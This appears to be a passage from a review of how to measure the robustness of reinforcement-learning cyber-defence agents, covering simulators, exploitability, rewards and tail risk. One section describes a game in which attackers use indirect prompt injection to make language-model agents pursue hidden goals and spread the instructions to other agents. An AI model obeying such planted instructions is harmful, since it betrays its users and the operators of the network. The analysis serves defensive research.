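| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 | 81% |

The poster interprets the negative figure to mean that the attacker could no longer win. But a negative gain means only that the last search failed, so the extra 32% is meaningless. The defender may well have improved, but we can't tell from −12.50 how much of the original 39.52 remains.

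The percentage reductions do not show that the method worked better in CAGE 2 than in PrimAITE. Percentages remove the difference in reward scale, but they still depend on how exploitable the initial defender was. In a single game, cutting the attacker's gain from 40 to 10 is a 75% reduction and cutting it from 12 to 6 is only a 50% reduction, but the defender is harder to exploit in the second case.

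The percentages also depend on how much of the true gain each search found at each stage. Suppose the true gain in PrimAITE was 0.02 throughout. A genetic algorithm that found 97% of it at the start and 18% at the end would produce almost exactly the published figures, even though the defender hadn't improved. That is an extreme case, and some of the reduction is probably real. But two different search methods in two different simulators are unlikely to have missed the same share of the true gain.

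### CyGym and larger networks

*CyGym* (2025) introduces a simulator for game-theoretic analysis and applies it to Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored intrusion campaign known for staying hidden inside networks for long periods. In the simulator, the attacker tries to compromise machines, each of which is either compromised or not, and the defender sees only part of what is happening.

Players in CyGym can act on any subset of the machines at once. With only 20 machines there are more than a million subsets, too many for ordinary reinforcement learning to compare at every step. The training method in *CyGym* therefore builds an action by changing one part at a time and keeping the few candidates with the highest learned estimates of future reward. This makes training feasible, but even with good estimates the attacker may fall short of a best response, because the search can miss the most damaging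 combination of machines.

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) extends the approach to large networks with a method called MetaDOAR and reports the players' payoffs. A high defender payoff implies low exploitability only if the attackers were found by a thorough search against that defender. MetaDOAR accepts a response once training converges or reaches a fixed number of updates. A fixed limit is reasonable when each run takes a lot of computation, but reaching it doesn't show that the search was thorough, since the short runs in CAGE 2 also had a fixed limit.

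### Networks of language-model agents

Lanier and colleagues tested regret-weighted payoff sampling, their method for choosing which policy pairings to simulate, on CyGym and on the Agentic Network Security Game, a new game that extends CyGym. In the new game, the machines on the network are agents run by language models. The attacker uses indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in content that an agent will read. The agent may then pursue the attacker's goals while still finishing its legitimate task, and it can pass the hidden instructions on to other agents.

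The defender can audit an agent, give it fresh instructions, reset it or isolate it, but has to choose between these actions using unreliable signals. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe the agents to learn which ones it still controls. The game is general-sum, as in CyGym.

The CyGym test used six policies per side. The researchers had already simulated 25 of the 36 pairings and asked how many of the other 11 each method needed. The test on the agentic game used seven policies per side, with 36 of the 49 pairings already simulated. The researchers measured how much each player could gain by switching only to another policy in the pool, and took the larger of the two gains.

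In both games, regret-weighted sampling reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one new pairing, while random sampling without a prediction model needed most of the available pairings. In CyGym, most of this advantage came from predicting the missing payoffs, since random sampling with the prediction model worked nearly as well. How pairings were chosen mattered more in the agentic game, as the table shows.

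| Method in the agentic game | Exploitability, in payoff units |
|---|---|
| Existing simulations only | 197,000 |
| Predictions plus one random pairing | 21,100 |
| Predictions plus two random pairings | 18,800 |
| Predictions plus three random pairings | 15,700 |

With random choices, the method needed four pairings to reach the level it otherwise reached with one. The paper describes all payoffs as scaled from 0 to 1, but these figures clearly are not, so they can't be read as shares of the payoff range. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, every method that simulated new pairings did equally well because the policies in the pool had similar payoffs.

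These results support using the method to save simulation time. They provide much less evidence about how well the defenders would withstand a real attacker, because the budget tests trained no new attackers.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Simulator | Search for attackers | Gap measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and colleagues | CAGE 2 | PPO, 23 rounds | Attacker's deviation gain | 65.75 in round 21, then no significant gain |
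| Palmer and colleagues | CAGE 4 | PPO, six rounds | Attacker's deviation gain | 44.09 in round 1, then no significant gain |
| Miles | CAGE 2 | PPO | Attacker's deviation gain | From 39.52 to −12.50 |
| Miles | PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | Attacker's deviation gain | From 0.01938 to 0.0036 |
| Lanier and colleagues | CyGym | None, six fixed attackers | Larger deviation gain within the pool | Lowest level after one new pairing |
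| Lanier and colleagues | Agentic network game | None, seven fixed attackers | Larger deviation gain within the pool | Lowest level after one new pairing |

None of these studies reports a full comparison between a mixture and its best single policy. Palmer and colleagues come closest with the round-14 policy in CAGE 2, but that is only one member of the mixture. For CAGE 4, they show that most single policies did almost as well as the mixture against the attackers' equilibrium mixture, but this test can't measure how exploitable each policy is. A fair comparison would require finding the single policy with the best worst-case payoff in the table, then training a new attacker against it with the same effort as against the mixture.

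The studies also report no tests of the final mixtures against attackers from outside the training loop. The last probes in CAGE 2 varied the starting network, the length of training and the shaping, but they all used the same learning algorithm, so they may all miss the same weaknesses. Suitable outside attackers already exist. Miles describes some that learned strategies developed with the offensive security team at BT, the British telecoms company, but they run in a separate simulator called Inflame. Rice and colleagues' hand-altered attacker, which increased two leading defenders' losses sixfold, would be easier to use because it already runs in CAGE 4.

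## What a robust defence means in operation

An operator wants to know whether a defender will hold up on a working network. A small measured gap supports a much narrower claim:

> In simulator *S* with payoff *u*, *n* independent training runs with budget *B* produced no attacker of class *C* that pushed the defender's expected payoff more than ε below the estimated game value, at confidence level 1 − δ.

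The attacker class covers which actions the attacker can take, what it can observe and how it learns. The budget is the number of training steps per run.

The last CAGE 2 probes by Palmer and colleagues support only a modest claim of robustness. Against the stronger of their two full-length PPO attackers, the defending mixture scored −29.5 ± 0.8. If we treat the estimated game value of −29.63 as exact, we can be roughly 95% confident, for each attacker separately, that it pushed the mixture no more than about 1.5 points below that value.

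That confidence accounts for chance variation in the test episodes, but not in training. Suppose *n* independent runs all fail to exceed epsilon. With confidence 1 − δ, the chance that one more run of the same kind would exceed it is at most 1 − δ^(1/*n*).

| Runs that all failed | Upper limit on the next run's chance of success, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

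After two failed runs, the chance that a third would succeed could still be 78%. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) review 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security. They recommend at least five training runs and prefer 20 or 50 for stronger claims, but 38 of the papers did not discuss multiple runs.

Researchers making the claim must also specify exactly what they tested. Rice and colleagues checked five published tables of CAGE 4 results. None gave all the details needed to compare the scores: the exact software, how the policy's random choices were sampled, the criterion for a correct recovery, and the attacker.

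### Choosing epsilon

Epsilon is in units of reward, so the operator has to convert it into harm. At CAGE 2 prices, 10 points equal any one of the following:

- one disruption of the operational server
- ten uses of Restore
- ten steps with a server under the attacker's full control
- 100 steps with an ordinary host under the attacker's full control

To convert steps into hours, the operator has to decide how long a step lasts. If a step represents six minutes, 10 points equal one hour of full control over a server.

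Suppose the operator expects 12 serious intrusions a year and will accept at most one extra disruption a year because the defender is imperfect. Each disruption lowers the defender's score by 10 points, so epsilon should be 10/12, or about 0.83 points per intrusion. With a standard deviation of 20 points per episode, a test would need about 4,400 episodes to estimate each payoff precisely enough to distinguish a gap that small from zero. An operator who can accept six extra disruptions a year could set epsilon at 5, which is much easier to test.

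The same 5 points could also represent five unnecessary Restores, which may be a minor nuisance. A cautious operator should assume that the whole gap consists of whichever harm damages the business most per point. The operator can assess that harm more directly by training another attacker whose only reward is causing it, such as minutes of factory downtime, and measuring how much it can cause. The attacker that lowers the total score most may not cause the most downtime. For example, the strongest attack on the public CAGE 2 defender gained most of its points by holding an enterprise server.

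### When the payoff doesn't track harm

Epsilon is only as meaningful as the reward function used to compute it. CAGE 4 deducts one point for each Restore a defender requests, even if the simulator discards the request because the agent is still busy with an earlier action. H-MARL Expert, one of the two leading CAGE 4 defenders, normally checks whether an agent is busy before sending it a request. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check, the defender's score fell by 145.98 points per episode, more than doubling its loss. The simulator carried out the same actions in both cases, so the extra loss involved no additional damage to the network.

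Even with the check on, the Restore penalty makes up 41.4% of the loss of KEEP, the other leading defender. It also accounts for 40.3 points of the 50.89-point gap between the two defenders. Some penalty is reasonable because wiping a machine interrupts work, but this one is the same for a laptop and a critical server.

Defenders learn different behaviour when their rewards change. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) used a language model to revise the rewards in the Cyberwheel simulator so that the defender would act more proactively. The paper suggests that a low reward value may lead a defender to deploy fewer decoys and more often take no action. Exploitability measured under one set of rewards therefore doesn't carry over to another.

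*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) proposes checking defenders against a count of compromised machines. The count for each step is the larger of the number compromised during the step and the number compromised at its end. It therefore includes machines that the attacker compromises and the defender recovers within a single step, which the usual reward misses.

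They also trained CAGE 2 defenders on a sparse reward, which gives one point when no machines are compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet. They used the B-line attacker to compare these with defenders trained on the standard reward.

| Average per episode | Sparse reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Successful privilege escalations, operational subnet | 0.33 | 8.12 |
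| Successful privilege escalations, enterprise subnet | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to hosts, whole network | 22.28 | 34.12 |

Bates and colleagues consider the sparse-reward defenders better aligned with security goals because they confine most intrusions to low-value user machines. But those defenders also allowed about nine times as many disruptions, so a factory owner might disagree, and no single payoff suits every organisation.

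Exploitability can be measured with any reward function. An operator who distrusts the standard reward can substitute a measure of harm, then use it to re-estimate the game value and train new attackers. This takes more computing, but the method is the same.

### When the simulator doesn't resemble the network

A defender can look safe in a simulator that omits something important about real networks. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop with 25 specialists, distinguishes two gaps. The virtualisation gap covers differences in machines, users and attackers, and the modelling gap covers how the simulator turns them into observations, actions, time steps and rewards.

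Some modelling errors favour the defender. Participants warned about "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised hosts taken from the simulator's internal state. No real monitoring tool could produce that list reliably. Timing can also be unrealistic, since a scan and a full restore may each take one step in a simulator but very different amounts of time in practice.

One such choice, the order of moves, can change a defender's score by far more than any useful epsilon. In MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, McFadden and colleagues trained a defender that always moved before the attacker. Reversing only the order lowered its score from −17.2 to −72.7. Two papers with several authors in common disagree about which order is standard. McFadden and colleagues say the defender moves first, while Bates and colleagues say the attacker does.

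Training on a random mixture of both orders helped, but training with the attacker first worked better. The defender trained that way scored −15.8 with the attacker first and −21.0 under the other order. When the simulator's accuracy is uncertain, it therefore makes sense to measure exploitability under several plausible versions and report the worst result.

Operators can also test on an emulated network, which runs real software. Training there is usually too slow, but replaying a few strong attackers is feasible. Miles describes CAESAR, a matched simulator and emulator in which defenders act through a commercial security agent and attackers use Cobalt Strike, a widely used attack tool. Training agents in the simulator and then transferring them was more than 1,000 times faster than training on a real system, and the team had made its first successful transfer.

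Replaying attacks in emulation catches only some simulator errors. If an attack works in the simulator but fails in emulation, the simulator is too generous to the attacker. But replay can't reveal attacks that the simulator wrongly rules out, because no learned attacker will have tried them.

### Attackers outside the training class

An exploitability search covers only the actions the simulator allows. The standard CAGE 4 attacker has nine kinds of action, including scanning, exploiting a service, gaining full control of a machine and disrupting operations. A learned attacker can combine the permitted actions in unexpected ways, but it can't write a new exploit or persuade an administrator to reveal a password.

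Agents run by language models can choose from a much wider range of actions. They can type commands, read documents they find on a machine and write code as they go. By 2026, such agents could complete long simulated intrusions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems. A defender with a small gap in CAGE 2 may never have faced a comparable attacker.

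But the learned attackers have far more practice. A training run of 5 million steps gives an attacker 50,000 episodes against one frozen defender. A real intruder rarely gets so many attempts, unless it obtains a copy of the defender and practises offline. A language-model agent starts with general knowledge of networks and may need only a few attempts, but it doesn't know how this particular defender behaves. Either kind of attacker could therefore find a weakness that the other misses.

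One response is to add language-model agents to the candidate attackers. Hicks and colleagues recommend that simulators support them alongside scripted and learned attackers. But such an agent loses its main advantage if it must choose from the same short list of actions, so the simulator's action set has to grow as well.

*CyGym* addresses one part of this problem, *zero-day* exploits, which use flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Both players know a probability distribution over possible exploits, but only the attacker knows which ones it has. A defender can then learn precautions, such as limiting connections between machines, that work against many unknown exploits. The guarantee is an average over that distribution, so it doesn't cover an exploit unlike any in the distribution.

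### Keeping the mixture as measured

In the earlier game with two servers, the optimal mixture guarantees −30 only while the attacker doesn't know which server the defender is watching. If the operator draws one policy at installation and keeps it for a year, intruders who discover which server it watches will attack the other. The expected payoff per intrusion then falls to 2/3 × (−40) + 1/3 × (−70) = −50, which is 20 points below the guarantee.

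An operator can't draw a new policy for each episode on a working network, because the network has no episodes. Hicks and colleagues note that real networks run continuously and that some intruders wait months or years before acting. The operator can't time a new draw to the start of an intrusion it hasn't noticed. It could redraw at random intervals, but the policy might then change during an attack, which could not happen in the original test. The best solution is to build the redrawing rule into the simulated defender and measure the whole system again.

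The individual policies also make random choices. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variation in KEEP's score between episodes to this randomness, and identical copies of KEEP scored up to 14.9 points apart on the same set of simulated networks. An operator who makes the policy always choose its most likely action, perhaps to simplify auditing, is running a different policy. If the random-number generator is predictable, an attacker could work out the policy's choices in advance.

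Human supervision can also affect how well the defender performs. Rice and colleagues used a script in place of a human supervisor and compared sending orders immediately with waiting until an agent was free. Waiting improved KEEP's score by 25.3 points per episode against the standard attacker and by 172.7 against their altered attacker. If people will override the defender in practice, the exploitability test should include a model of how they do so.

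Fixed weights are easier to ensure. Miles expects defence agents to run in places where limited connections and security rules make retraining difficult. The installed defender would then remain the one the researchers measured. Any later change to the policies or their weights would require a new search.

### An unexploitable defence can still lose badly

A defender with a gap of zero can still lose heavily, because the gap measures only how far it falls short of the best possible defender. In CAGE 2, the estimated game value is equivalent to three disruptions of the operational server in every intrusion.

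Part of that loss comes from the design of the game. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the attacker has a permanent foothold to rule out trivial defences. On a real network, the operator may be able to close the entry point, add sensors or separate the factory more strictly from the office. If one of these changes raised the game value from −30 to −20, it would save 10 points per intrusion against the strongest attacker. Retraining the defender on the original network could not guarantee a score above −30.

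An operator therefore needs two limits, one on the gap between the game value and the defender's worst payoff, and one on the worst payoff itself. If the gap is large, the operator needs a better defender. If the gap is small but the worst payoff is still unacceptable, the operator needs to change the network.

### Rare disasters

Both limits concern average payoffs, which can hide rare disasters. A defender that always scores −30 has the same expected payoff as one that scores 0 in 97% of intrusions and −1,000 in the other 3%. The two defenders can have the same exploitability, but an organisation that couldn't survive a loss of 1,000 would strongly prefer the first defender.

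Over ten intrusions, the second defender has a 26% chance of at least one disaster. It also has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test episodes without one, which would make it appear perfect.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average result over a chosen percentage of worst cases, here the worst 5%. The first defender's CVaR is −30. The second's is −600, because its worst 5% consists of 3% of all cases at −1,000 and 2% at zero.

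Bates and colleagues recommend reporting CVaR, and their MiniCAGE results support this recommendation. Defenders trained on the sparse reward had fewer compromised machines per step on average than those trained on the standard reward (1.29 versus 1.41), but more in the worst 5% of cases (3.11 versus 2.02). Bates and colleagues present sparse rewards as less risky overall, which is true of their tests in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, but not of those in MiniCAGE.

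An ordinary exploitability test trains the attacker to lower the defender's average score, so the CVaR measured against that attacker isn't a worst-case figure. To find the worst case, the tester has to train another attacker to make the tail as bad as possible. This search can't leave out mixtures of attacks, as a search for the lowest average can. Suppose the defender always loses 50 points to one attack, and loses 100 points to another in 2% of intrusions and nothing otherwise. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 50 for the first attack and 40 for the second. An attacker that chooses between them at random with equal probability causes a loss of 100 in 1% of cases and 50 in half of them, so the average loss in the worst 5% rises to 60, more than either attack causes alone.

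### When the attacker has other goals

Real attackers usually want something other than the defender's loss. In *CyGym*, the defender earns points for completed work and loses points for its own actions and for compromised machines. The attacker gains points for compromised machines but not for work that fails to finish. Resetting a machine can therefore hurt the defender without helping the attacker.

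Such a game may have no single equilibrium value. The intruder described earlier gains as much from copying a database as from copying it and then wiping the server. If the defender loses 20 points in the first case and 60 in the second, and can prevent neither, either attack can occur in equilibrium, but the second leaves the defender 40 points worse off.

The defender can still have a worst-case guarantee. If *u*_D is the defender's own payoff, the best guarantee is

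max over *x* of min over *a* of *u*_D(*x*, *a*)

This is the value of a zero-sum game defined by the defender's payoff alone, so a tester can still train attackers on the negative of that payoff. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants. A small deviation gain, the measure Lanier and colleagues use, doesn't provide that guarantee.

The worst case may be too pessimistic. In the example, it assumes the intruder will wipe the server for no profit. An operator could also train attackers on plausible goals, such as ransom or theft, and report that result separately. It is more realistic than the worst case only if real intruders have those goals.

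### The cost of preparing for the worst

A defender that prepares for the worst attacker usually does worse against weak ones. In the earlier game with policies D1 and D2, suppose 90% of intruders use attack A1 and 10% use A2. Always playing D1 scores −13 on average. The optimal mixture scores −30, so its guarantee lowers the average score by 17 points per intrusion. D1 has the better average whenever more than a third of intruders use A1.

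McFadden and colleagues' results show a similar cost in MiniCAGE.

| Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against both at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line only | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Both at random | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained against both attackers scored 21 points worse than the specialist against B-line and 25 points better against Meander. On these figures, the specialist has the better average if B-line carries out more than about 54% of intrusions.

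An operator should be cautious about relying on such a calculation. The proportions come from past intrusions, and attackers can change their methods once they learn how the defender behaves. They also exclude attacks that nobody has tried yet, and a specialist may be highly exploitable by one of those.

A specialist may not do well against weaker attackers. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) modified Meander so that it sometimes wasted turns attacking machines it already controlled. Simple untrained defenders lost less to this version, as expected, but five of the six trained defenders lost more. The score of one of them, the CAGE 2 runner-up, fell from −19.45 to −26.83, probably because the new attacker was less predictable.

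The selectors in the CAGE 2 competition switched to a specialist only after recognising a weak attacker. This is also risky, because a capable attacker could imitate B-line for a few steps, wait for the defender to switch and then change its plan.

An operator can compromise by setting a limit on exploitability and choosing the defence that does best against common attackers within it. The limit, epsilon, is the amount of worst-case protection the operator is willing to give up for better everyday results. In the D1 and D2 game, D1 scores −10 against A1 and −40 against A2, while D2 scores −50 and −20. With a limit of 4 points, the defender can play D1 up to 70% of the time, which gives −22 against A1 and −34 against A2. Its average against the mostly weak intruders is 0.9 × (−22) + 0.1 × (−34) = −23.2, almost 7 points better than the optimal mixture, and no attacker can push its expected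 score below −34.

### New networks and corrupted inputs

"Robust" can also mean that a defender works on networks it hasn't seen before. Exploitability in one simulated network doesn't measure this, because the attacker changes while the network stays the same. When Wolk and colleagues swapped operating systems and services between a few CAGE 2 machines, their two strongest defenders lost 2.5 to 3.1 times as much against the same attackers. Adding new attack paths, which the team considers a more likely mistake in practice, increased the defenders' losses by only about 25%.

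Training on many networks seems to help defenders generalise. Miles describes a team that used GPT-4 to generate 80 network configurations and found that performance on unseen networks improved with the number of training networks. Defenders designed to generalise need not perform worse in ordinary conditions. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports a mean reward of −2,773 for such defenders and −2,825 for standard PPO defenders, a negligible difference given standard deviations of over 900. But good average results on new networks don't show that a defender can resist an attacker trained against it on any one of them.

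Another kind of robustness is resistance to corrupted inputs. An intruder might delete logs or generate false alerts so that the defender restores healthy machines and ignores compromised ones. Hicks and colleagues cite FARLAND, an early cyber-defence simulator in which the attacker could manipulate what the defender observed. A defender with zero exploitability in a simulator that doesn't allow this may still fail once its observations are corrupted.

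Exploitability can cover unfamiliar networks and misleading logs or alerts if researchers enlarge the game. They can draw a different network for each episode, or let the attacker choose the network if they want a worst-case guarantee. They can also add log tampering and false alerts to the attacker's actions. The larger game will have a different value, and strong attackers will probably be harder to train in it, so a small gap in the original game doesn't show that the gap will be small in the larger one.
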